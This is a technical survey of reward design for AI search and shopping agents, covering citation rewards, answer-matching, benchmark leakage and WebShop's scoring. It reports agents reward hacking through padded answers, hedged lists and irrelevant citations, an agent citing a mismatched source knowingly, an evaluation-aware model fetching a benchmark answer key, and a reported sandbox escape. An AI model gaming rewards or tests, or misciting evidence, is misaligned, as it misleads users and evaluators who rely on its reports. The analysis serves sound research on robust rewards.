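Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could train reward models on their data, perhaps combined with objective measures of quality. They did not train such a model, so its behaviour can only be inferred.

If an irrelevant citation helps an answer win about as much as a supporting one, a reward model that predicts the votes accurately will reward both about equally. But irrelevant citations are easier to produce, because the agent can use any page from the search results. To support a claim, it has to find a page that contains it, and may have to drop the claim if no such page exists. Reinforcement learning on this reward would probably teach the policy to add links, with little incentive to check that they support its claims. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not help, because the reward model would only learn the same preference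 more precisely.

There are two reasons to expect a milder outcome. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it might detect signs of poor support that a regression on three counts averages out. The coefficients also describe differences between real products, and voters might well dislike an answer with 200 links. But a reward model trained on those products' answers would have had few such answers in its training data, so it could keep rewarding extra links beyond the number voters like.

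A partial remedy is to fit the feature terms with the rest of the model, then leave them out when scoring. LMSYS does this for its rankings. When it controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped from 6th place to 11th. Applied to a reward, this correction would remove most of the gain from padding an answer with links. It could not add a reward for citations that support the claim, because the votes contain so little information about support. Shao and colleagues instead trained their research agent, DR Tulu, on rubrics. They used questions from Search Arena as training tasks, but not the votes.

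### Three ways a citation can mislead

A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. It may also be real and accurate, but the agent found it only after settling on an answer. A reward that detects one of these faults can miss the others.

Invented sources are the easiest to catch because a program can look up the address or identifier. *ReportBench* (2025) manually checked research agents' reports and found one that supported a claim about a bus-passenger counting system with a link that led nowhere. Invented sources have become rare in some settings. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of agents answering biomedical questions, found about 35 invented identifiers among 4,863, or 0.7%. Two of the models, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, gave real identifiers more than 99.5% of the time. A third, GLM-5.1, did so only 84.7% of the time, mostly because it wrote clinical-trial numbers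 from memory.

Real sources that do not support the claim are much more common. In the same audit, 15.9% of 4,649 real citations pointed to the wrong paper, according to a judge model that compared each claim with the cited record. *BizSage* (2026) reports a cruder form of this error in literature surveys written by InternAgent-1.5, a research agent. Only five of the agent's citations were invented, but about 40% of the valid ones came from unrelated fields. *BizSage* also presents a competing system, which invented none of its own 894 citations, so the comparison isn't neutral. Still, nearly everything InternAgent-1.5 cited would have passed a check that the source exists.

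Commercial research agents have the same weakness. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two earlier evaluations. In one, the cited pages supported from 78% of claims for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which drew its tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Shao and colleagues measured precision, which reflects how many citations are good, and recall, which reflects how many claims have the support they need. On questions about scientific literature, OpenAI's Deep Research reached 77.4% precision but only 43.1% recall, and Perplexity's equivalent reached 47.3% and 37.6%. OpenAI's links were usually relevant, but many claims still lacked adequate support. The recall figures may be a little low because these products cite whole web pages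 and the evaluators had to download the text.

Citation audits also contain errors. A 2026 preprint reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figure, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) redid the work and withdrew the figure. The software had extracted the references from PDF files, a process that can drop a space and make a genuine identifier look invented, or mistake a fragment of a table for a reference to a missing work. A training reward that extracted citations this way would penalize agents for extraction errors.

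The hardest fault to catch is a source found after the agent has chosen its answer, since the source can be genuine and the sentence it supports can be true. *Chaining the Evidence* gives an example from an agent trained only to match known answers. The question gave clues about two married spies, one of whom had helped a journalist research a novel, and asked for the journalist's nationality, which was Australian. After 37 rounds the agent had not identified the spies. In its reasoning, it decided to answer "American" because the question might concern a different journalist who would still be American. It then named the columnist David Ignatius and cited his Wikipedia page, which does say that he is American.

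A checker that judged each sentence separately would approve that citation, and Search Arena would label it as support, but the link between Ignatius and the spies had no source. The agent had no evidence for its answer and cited a page about something else, whereas in the cherry-picking that worried WebGPT's developers, an agent leaves out contrary evidence it has read.

### Rewarding each supported claim

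A developer can avoid the voters' blind spot by paying the agent for support directly. In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues added such a reward to their rubrics. A judge model splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the passages it cites. It gives a recall mark *r* of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision mark *p* of 1 or 0 for whether the passages are relevant at all. A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1, and *r* is 1 if it needed no citation and 0 if it did. The software combines the two marks into an F1 score, a kind of average that is low whenever either mark is low:

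F1 = 2rp ÷ (r + p), or 0 if both marks are 0

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

Suppose an answer makes four claims. The first has full support, the second has partial support from a relevant passage, the third cites an irrelevant passage, and the fourth is common knowledge with no citation. Their F1 scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If all the identifiers are real, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.8.

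Unlike the votes in Search Arena, this reward clearly separates supporting citations from irrelevant ones. An answer earns 1 if all its claims are fully supported and 0.4 if its citations are all real but irrelevant. However, it earns 0 if all its claims needed citations and it has none, so an agent that has found no evidence still scores higher by citing an irrelevant passage than by citing nothing. This follows from the formula. Shao and colleagues do not report that their agent learned to do it, and the shortcut they do name is word-for-word copying.

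It is hard to say how much the citation reward contributed, because the rubrics were also used throughout training. During reinforcement learning, citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%, according to a judge not used in training. When the team split one run in two at step 650 and trained both branches to step 1,300, the branch without the citation reward averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks and the branch with it averaged 60.6. The reward required so many calls to the judge that it slowed training dramatically, so the team switched it off in the main run at step 650. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The rubrics alone seem to have preserved good citations only for a while, though no controlled comparison covers those later steps.

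### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Scoring claims separately would not have caught the answer about David Ignatius. *Chaining the Evidence* describes a reward that also depends on whether the supported claims lead to the answer. The reward relies on artificial questions that software builds by linking facts and disguising the names.

One of these questions asks who took over a road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a charity that raises money for three health organisations to a hospital in a stone-built city that was once a capital, then to the city's bus depot, a nearby highway, and a scenic stretch of that highway that became a separate road. An agent trained only on final answers identified the road from the last clues and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, with a genuine citation for the transfer. It did not identify the city, which was Kingston, Ontario. In its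 reasoning it considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then left the city out.

Before training, a language model breaks each question into short statements with placeholders for the unknown names, such as "E4 is a hospital in E5". After each attempt, the software and a judge model compute the reward in three steps:

1. The judge looks in the final answer for a name for every placeholder. A statement survives only if the answer names everything in it. The names don't have to match a stored key.
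2. The software takes up to 20 addresses cited in the answer and collects the text that the agent saw from those pages. The judge keeps the statements that this text fully supports.
3. The software links statements that share a name and, starting from the final answer, keeps only those it can reach through the links.

The citation score is the fraction of statements left. A citation to an invented URL gets no credit, because the agent never saw any text there. But in the second step the judge reads all the cited text together, so an agent can attach a citation to the wrong sentence without losing credit.

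The citation score then adjusts the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation score ÷ best citation score in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose the road question has ten statements. A thorough attempt keeps nine of them and earns 1. An attempt that takes a shortcut to the right answer and keeps only three earns 0.7 + 0.3 × (3 ÷ 9), or 0.8. A wrong answer earns 0, however good its citations are.

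The effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. If two of the four attempts are wrong, the group-relative formula gives the thorough attempt an advantage of +1.21 and the shortcut +0.77. Training still reinforces the shortcut, but less strongly. If the group has one thorough attempt and three shortcuts, all correct, the advantages are +1.73 for the thorough attempt and −0.58 for each shortcut. A reward for the answer alone would give all four the same score and produce no update. The citation reward therefore discourages shortcuts most on questions that the agent can already answer.

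The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on four sets of difficult search questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each set, with the average in the last column.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Then reward for the answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
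| Then full citation reward | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| Same, without the check for names | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| Same, without the check for links | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
| Same, but paid to wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |

Without the check for links, the agent learned to exploit the reward by citing pages about people or places that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with its answer. This resembles the padding that Search Arena's votes would probably encourage. The limit of 20 addresses guards against a simpler trick, citing many pages in the hope that some of them help.

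Giving wrong answers the citation reward was worse than having no citation reward. In a group with few correct answers, a wrong answer with good citations could score above the group's average, and training then reinforced it. Raising the citation share of the reward from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered the average score from 36.6 to 32.4.

The researchers also counted supported statements in answers from a larger model, using questions that every version of it could solve. Each question had about ten statements. After imitation training, the answers connected an average of 4.5 of them to the conclusion. Rewarding only correct final answers lowered this to 4.0. The citation reward raised it to 5.2, but about half of each chain of evidence was still missing.

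The reward also depends on a judge model. When people checked its decisions on ten trajectories, it had judged 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the statements correctly. Those trajectories came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check cannot show whether the trained agent had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

One of the paper's own success stories gives some reason for caution, because the agent cited a page after noting that it did not match the question. The agent, trained with the citation reward, correctly named the spies and the Australian journalist Godfrey Blunden. Most of the chain was sound. One clue said that a spy had accidentally blown his cover to a group of foreign officers in Asia. In its reasoning, the agent noted that its source instead described an old acquaintance recognising him, and added "but we can cite that". Its final answer listed the source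 as confirmation of the clue.

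## Search agents rewarded for matching a known answer

A question-answering search agent is usually rewarded for matching a known answer. The developer collects questions with short known answers, such as a name, a date or a place, and software compares the agent's final answer with the stored reference. The reward does not depend on the agent's citations or on how it got the answer. The agent receives the same reward whether it researched the question, remembered the answer, or copied it from a page that lists the test questions with their solutions.

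### Scoring the match

The strictest comparison is exact match, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer is identical to the reference answer, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists it as the reward for Search-R1, a 2025 system that trains a language model to use a search engine. A looser version, cover exact match, accepts any answer that contains the reference answer.

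Two other measures give partial credit by counting words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. *ZeroSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents on simulated search results, computes it as

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

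Suppose a question asks for a city and the reference is "San Francisco". The table gives the score for several answers.

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is San Francisco | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A 50-word list of cities that includes San Francisco | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
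| San Diego | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the known answer is "San Francisco", exact match gives no credit to a correct answer written as a full sentence. Recall gives full credit to any answer that includes both words, however long it is. F1 penalises extra words, but it gives "San Diego" a score of 0.5 for sharing one word with the known answer, almost as much as it gives the correct sentence. All four measures give "SF" no credit.

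F1 also gives an agent some incentive to hedge by listing several answers. If it lists *k* candidates of equal length with no words in common, and one of them is right, its F1 is 2 ÷ (*k* + 1). If it considers the candidates equally likely and picks one, it averages 1 ÷ *k*. With four candidates, the list scores 0.4 and the guess averages 0.25. With two, listing both is better unless the agent is more than two-thirds sure of one of them. Exact match removes this incentive because any such list scores 0.

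### Padding and lists learned in training

Agents have learned some of these shortcuts in training. In early runs for *ZeroSearch*, exact match often led to reward hacking, with the agent writing very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match would have scored those answers 0, so the reward was presumably closer to cover exact match. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared the rewards and found the same lengthy answers with cover exact match. Strict exact match made responses shorter but gave the worst test results, and F1 gave the best. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1 as well.

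*MaskSearch* (2025) describes two shortcuts that its agent learned. When the reward was recall, the agent padded its answers with irrelevant information, and its real performance suffered. The developers then added a penalty for length, which made the answers much shorter, but the agent began listing several possible answers. Using a judge model's verdict as the reward instead raised performance by 34.7 points over recall alone and by 19.5 over recall with the penalty. A model also graded this comparison, which may have favoured the agent trained on a model's verdicts. Still, the gaps are large, and the developers had seen the lists of answers themselves.

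Some recent systems use a judge, which can accept "SF" for "San Francisco" and reject a list of cities. *LexiHorizon* (2026), for example, has a judge score each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 using a fixed rubric.

### Adding rewards for good searching

A score for the final answer gives the agent no direct guidance on when to search or how to use the results, so some developers add rewards for these things. Verma describes a four-billion-parameter search agent that learned to exploit such a reward. It was a weighted sum of F1, a bonus for grounding, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The grounding bonus measured how far the words of the answer overlapped with the retrieved passages. In outline,

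reward = F1 + grounding bonus − penalties

The agent could earn the bonus even when its answer was wrong. At about step 500, it got 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88%, but exact-match accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the agent's outputs exceeded the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the underlying problem.

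F1 alone was not to blame for this, since the agent raised its reward through the terms that Verma had added to F1. The fix was to multiply those terms by a gate that depends on F1:

gate = F1 × σ(F1), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

reward = F1 + gate × (grounding bonus − penalties)

If the added terms total 0.4, a completely wrong answer earns 0.4 under the plain sum and 0 with the gate. A fully correct answer earns 1.4 under the plain sum and 1.29 with the gate. The gate matters most on hard questions, where every attempt in a group may be wrong. Under the plain sum, those attempts can still earn different rewards, so training reinforces whichever attempt looks best grounded. With the gate, they all earn 0 and the group produces no update.

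When an answer is wrong, the gate cancels the penalties as well as the bonus, so a wrong answer scores the same after twenty searches as after one. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate removes almost all of the signal. The gate also has the flaws of F1. "San Diego" has an F1 of 0.5, which opens the gate to 0.31, while a fully correct answer opens it only to 0.73. *SAAS* (2026), which penalises unnecessary searches, avoids this by applying its penalty only when F1 is exactly 1. *LexiHorizon* instead encourages more searching, and multiplies its bonus for search effort by the judge's score.

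Verma also tested simpler rewards. With F1 alone, the agent made more and more useless searches, and training collapsed by about step 600. Training with the added terms but no gate did not collapse, though the agent did worse than the one trained with the gate. The final agent's accuracy is unclear because two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the conflict.

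### Why the reward cannot detect copying

The gate credits good searching only when the answer is right, but it doesn't establish that the searching produced the answer. Verma notes that two agents can have the same exact-match accuracy even though one relies on what it finds and the other answers from memory. An agent could also get the same score by copying the answer from a published test key if there is answer leakage, meaning that the agent can reach the reference answer during the task.

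Most of the questions used in WebGPT (2021) came from Reddit, so an agent with a live browser could have found the original thread and copied a popular reply. To prevent this, Nakano and colleagues removed every search result and link that led to Reddit or Quora. The browser also showed an error message in place of any page that shared a sequence of ten words with the question or, where there was one, the reference answer. These rules were part of the browser, so they applied during both training and testing.

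Both rules have gaps. Blocking two sites does not block copies elsewhere, and a paraphrased copy may not share any ten-word sequence with the original. Matching rewards also require short answers, and an answer like "San Francisco" is too short to trigger the second rule. That rule can therefore catch only pages that repeat the question, and only if the question has at least ten words. It can also hide a legitimate source that happens to share the question's wording.

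### Search-time contamination

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often an agent with open web access finds material from the test itself. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on 6,803 questions from six public medical benchmarks, and checked its searches for three levels of leakage:

1. Benchmark metadata leaks when the search results include the address of a site that hosts the benchmark or similar exam material. Software detects this by comparing each address with a list of patterns.
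2. Question context leaks when the agent retrieves the question's exact wording, or very specific background to it, without the answer. Software finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
3. An explicit answer leaks when the agent retrieves the question and its answer together. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, flags a page only if it contains long verbatim passages from the question paired with the correct answer.

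The judge was fairly reliable. On 160 questions that people had also checked, it found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms. The metadata test is much cruder. Its patterns include "question", "quiz" and "test", so it could flag an ordinary page about a blood test.

The table shows how many questions had an explicit leak, and the agent's accuracy on each whole benchmark with web search off and on.

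| Benchmark | Questions | With an explicit leak | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

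Leakage was most common on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions from 2022 that many exam-preparation sites reproduce. But explicit leaks cannot explain most of the benefit of web search. Search added 12 points on MedXpertQA, although the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's 24.8% overall accuracy and its 20.8% accuracy on questions without metadata leakage. Metadata leakage is a poor basis for the estimate because the agent did worse on questions with leakage in two of the other benchmarks. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added at most two points.

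The published figures for MedMCQA allow a better estimate. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with an explicit leak and about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, leakage raised the overall score by roughly 2.5 points. The true figure could be higher, because agents tend to search longer on harder questions, which gives them more chances to find a leak.

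When the agent found an answer, it usually adopted that answer. On MedMCQA, its working answer was correct 19% of the time on the turn of an explicit leak and 79% of the time one turn later. This somewhat exaggerates the jump, because the researchers counted turns with no working answer as wrong. In one trajectory, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its own reasoning.

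Frequent leaks do not always inflate scores. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much.

### Agents that confirm what they already know

An agent can also earn the reward by remembering the answer, even if no page leaks it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp, a public set of 1,266 questions designed to require persistent browsing. Each model had four attempts per question, without any tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, got at least one attempt right on 44.5% of the questions. That is high for a test of browsing, although it overstates what the model reliably knows, because four attempts make a lucky guess more likely.

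The next experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of pages. The researchers removed every page that supported a correct answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without search and 6.2% when they could search the remaining pages. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

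The researchers also found that more than half of the agents' queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and this share grew as the search went on. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models in this part of the study used it within three rounds in less than a third of cases. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it.

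The experiment with missing evidence supports this less strongly than the query analysis does. The remaining pages included documents chosen to be misleading, and an agent that gives up a correct guess after reading them may be trusting its search results too much. Starting from a guess can also be a sensible way to search, but it becomes a problem when the model has no good guess.

The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. They discarded any question that one of three annotators could solve within 30 minutes. Without search, all the models they tested scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. GLM 5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% against 51.4%) but lower on the new questions (33.9% against 37.6%).

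The new questions seem about as hard as the BrowseComp ones. People who tried both sets using only web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar times. Memory is therefore a likely cause of the drop, though the experiment cannot rule out other differences, such as how well search engines cover very recent and obscure facts.

A matching reward gives the same score for confirming a guess from memory as for discovering the answer through search. On questions the model half knows, confirming a guess may also take fewer steps and succeed more often, so training would tend to favour it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested only finished models and did not measure this effect. A reward for supported citations could discourage uncited answers from memory, but an agent can still guess first and find the citation afterwards.

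### The BrowseComp answer key

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes agents reaching leaked answers more deliberately. Anthropic originally reported that a team of agents running on the model scored 86.81% on BrowseComp. In March 2026, an improved detection system flagged "unintended solutions" to 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell to 86.57%.

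The same system flagged three more cases in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the run's score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Anthropic linked the correction to a post about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model reportedly worked out which benchmark the question came from and obtained the answer key. The counts in the system card do not separate such cases from those where an agent came across a leaked answer.

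The effect on the score was only about a quarter of a percentage point in each run. The incident matters more for defences against leakage, because many assume that an agent finds leaked answers by accident. An agent that identifies the benchmark can search for the answer key on purpose, and may keep trying after the first page fails to load.

### What the defences miss

A blocklist prevents the agent from opening known sources of leaks. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked addresses that matched any of 27 patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, and the study sites Course Hero and Studocu. Others cover single pages, such as a Hacker News discussion and several blog posts. The method's weakness is that someone has to discover a leak before adding it to the list. Wang and colleagues found one leak in an academic paper that reproduced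 questions from MedXpertQA. Blocking every paper that might do this would also remove legitimate sources.

Anthropic supplemented the list by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every transcript for signs of a leaked answer. People then checked the transcripts it flagged. A later version of the detection system still found three cases that the first had missed. Transcript review can correct a test score after the run, but to protect training it would have to happen before the algorithm uses the reward.

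Benchmark authors can also publish their answers in encrypted form. This stops search engines from displaying the answers as ordinary text, so an agent is unlikely to find one by accident. But researchers who want to grade their own systems need the key, so authors often make it public. An agent that can run code may be able to decrypt the answers if it finds both the file and the key. Encryption also doesn't stop other people from posting readable copies.

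Fresh questions keep agents from answering from memory, as the scores below 2% on LiveBrowseComp show, but only for a limited time. The LiveBrowseComp dataset is public on Hugging Face, so an agent with open web access could find it there. Later models may also learn the facts in training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that even a private test set loses its protection once it becomes reachable online. Fresh questions would also be expensive to produce for a training set of thousands, because each LiveBrowseComp question needed a human author and several independent checkers.

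An offline page collection gives the developer the most control over what an agent can find. The developer can remove leaked answers once and use the same pages in every run. This does not prevent answers from memory, and the models that scored well without tools on BrowseComp-Plus would have done so however clean its pages were. A restricted collection can also contain the source of the test. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. But when Wang and colleagues tried 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from the abstracts of medical papers that Valyu can search, they found contamination in most of them. (They give the rate as 65% in one place and 78% in another.)

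Taking an agent off the internet does not help if the answers are inside its environment, as with the answer files that agents can read in WebArena. Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether that breach reached an answer key. Because leakage of this kind depends on the model, its tools and its access in a particular run, benchmark developers cannot guarantee that every later run will be clean, and Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should report leakage with each score.

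### Whether training reinforces leakage

None of these sources shows that training has taught a search agent to look for leaked answers. Wang and colleagues, *LiveBrowseComp* and Anthropic all studied agents that had already been trained, so their evidence concerns test scores. The shortcuts that agents were shown to learn from matching rewards were padding, listing candidates and, in Verma's case, giving answers that looked well grounded.

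Training could still plausibly reinforce the use of leaked answers. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question. Three do honest research and fail, and the fourth searches for the question's exact wording, finds a page with the answer and copies it. Only the fourth attempt earns a reward, so training makes every action in it more likely, including the search for the exact wording. Comparing answers with the reference more accurately would not prevent this, because the copied answer is correct. Searching for the exact wording would not help the agent with a question that nobody has posted online before.

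Some training experiments could not have revealed this effect because their agents could not browse the live web, where most test answer keys are. *ZeroSearch* trained its agent on documents generated by a language model, and Verma used a fixed index of Wikipedia pages.

A direct test would compare how often an agent finds leaked answers before and after training on the live web. Wang and colleagues came close by testing both Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it came from. But they report only accuracy for the original model, so their results can't show whether training made the agent more likely to search for the answer key.

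## WebShop: a reward computed from product attributes

Software can compare a search agent's short answer with a stored reference, but many different products may suit the same shopping request. WebShop, a simulated online store from Princeton University, compares the agent's purchase with the request point by point and gives credit for each match, so a purchase that leaves out part of the request still earns some reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, wanted a reward that software could compute without the human judgments that WebGPT needed. The first agent they trained on this reward learned to shop faster, but it did not get more orders completely right.

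### The store and the requests

Yao and colleagues copied 1,181,436 product listings from Amazon, covering fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. An agent starts at a search page, types a query and gets up to 50 products, ten to a page. The search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query and always returns the same results for the same query. The agent can open a product, read the description, select options such as a size or colour, go back, or search again. The episode ends when the agent clicks "Buy".

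Each product also has a hidden list of attributes, which are short phrases such as "long lasting" or "dry skin". The team used software to search the titles and descriptions in each category for word pairs that were common in some products and rare in others. They read the 200 highest-scoring pairs per category and removed those that were unreadable or too vague, such as "hair color". This left 670 attributes, with an average of 3.1 per product. The agent never sees the list, but it can often read the same phrases in the product's text. The attributes therefore reflect what sellers wrote, and nobody tested whether those claims were true.

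The requests came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw one target product, wrote a request for it, and ticked the attributes and options that the request included. The team added a price limit somewhat above the target's price. One of the 12,087 requests asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. For scoring, this request consists of two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour "black and blue") and the price limit.

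The formula uses only the scored version. A detail that the worker wrote into the sentence but did not tick does not affect the reward. In one recorded episode, the request was for an "o neck" blouse, and buying a top with "V Neck" in its title earned the full reward.

### The formula

The reward for a purchase is

reward = type factor × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

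"Price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise, and the 1 in the denominator counts the price condition. The type factor, between 0 and 1, lowers the reward if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. The reward is 0 if the episode ends without a purchase.

Yao and colleagues report a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a success rate, which is the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. The agent can succeed without finding the target product, because any product that matches on every point earns a reward of 1.

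Every point has the same weight, so buying shoes in the wrong size loses as much reward as buying shoes that lack the phrase "easy to use", although the wrong size makes them useless. The reward also doesn't depend on how far the price is below the limit, or on the product's pictures, reviews or seller.

### The product-type factor

The reward includes a type factor because very different products can share attributes and options. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. The factor depends mainly on how many nouns the two products' titles share, and partly on their categories.

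The formula printed in the paper appears to contain a mistake. It sets the factor to 0 if the titles share no nouns, to 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1, to 0.5 if the overlap is above 0.2 and both the broad and the detailed category match, and to 1 in all other cases. Under these rules, the target product's title and categories would match, giving it a factor of 0.5, so no agent could succeed by buying it. A product from the wrong category with an overlap of 0.15 would get 1.

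The released code does the reverse. It first computes the overlap as the share of nouns in the target's title that also appear in the purchased product's title. It then runs two category tests. The first checks whether the team found both products with the same sub-category query when it collected the listings, and the second checks whether the products share at least two levels of Amazon's category path. The table gives the resulting factor.

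| Title overlap | At least one category test passed | Both category tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0 but below 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The factor of 0.5 therefore penalizes a product that fails all three tests, whereas the printed version applies it to a product that passes them.

Even in the code, the factor is a rough filter. A title that shares just over a fifth of the target's nouns passes, whatever the category. In one recorded episode, the request was for a universal remote control with batteries included, and the purchase was a set of six cabinet lights that came with a remote control and batteries. The title overlap was 0.23 and both category tests failed, but the lights earned a reward of 1. The filter can also be too strict. When the request was for a yellow travel-sized bag, a yellow travel bag with the right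 colour and price passed both category tests, but its title overlap was only 0.08 and it earned 0.07.

### What partial credit pays for

Suppose an agent looking for the sneakers opens the page for a waterproof, soft-soled pair at $80. The pair meets three of the request's four scored points, so buying it without selecting a colour earns a reward of 3/4. If the page offers black and blue, one more click would raise the reward to 1. But if the pair comes only in white, the agent has to choose between buying it anyway and looking for another.

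Let *p* be the probability that further searching leads to a perfect match, and suppose that the agent otherwise earns no reward. The expected reward for continuing is then *p*, which exceeds the reward for buying the white sneakers only if *p* is above 0.75. The agents in the paper completed fewer than 30% of their tasks. An agent with that success rate maximises its expected reward by buying the sneakers, even though the user did not ask for them.

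The threshold is lower if the agent has something to fall back on. If a failed search still ends in a purchase worth *f*, continuing pays when

p > (0.75 − f) ÷ (1 − f)

With a fallback worth 0.5, *p* has to be above 0.5. If the agent can always go back and buy the first pair, *f* is 0.75 and the threshold is zero, so looking further can only help. In one demonstration, a worker looking for a pillow cover shopped this way, opening several products and then returning to the first. Yao and colleagues' agents chose each click from the current page alone, so they could not reliably return to an earlier product. Giving the agent its previous page and its last five actions lowered its score from 59.9 to 57.3.

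Many training algorithms also discount later rewards, which raises the threshold. With a 1% discount per step and five extra steps, the threshold probability for an agent with no fallback would rise from 0.75 to 0.79.

If the reward were 1 for a complete match and 0 for anything else, the white sneakers would get a reward of 0, and the agent would do better to take any chance of a perfect match than to buy them. The table compares the two rewards for a group of four attempts at the sneaker request. The advantages are calculated with the group-relative formula (GRPO), which many later shopping agents use but Yao and colleagues did not.

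| Attempt | Partial credit | Advantage | Pass or fail | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a complete match | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Buys the white pair | 0.75 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Buys the white pair | 0.75 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Buys nothing | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with partial credit makes the agent more likely to buy the white pair, while a pass-or-fail reward makes it less likely to. But partial credit helps on hard requests, because when no attempt finds a complete match, it still favours the white sneakers over sandals or no purchase. The pass-or-fail reward produces no update in that case.

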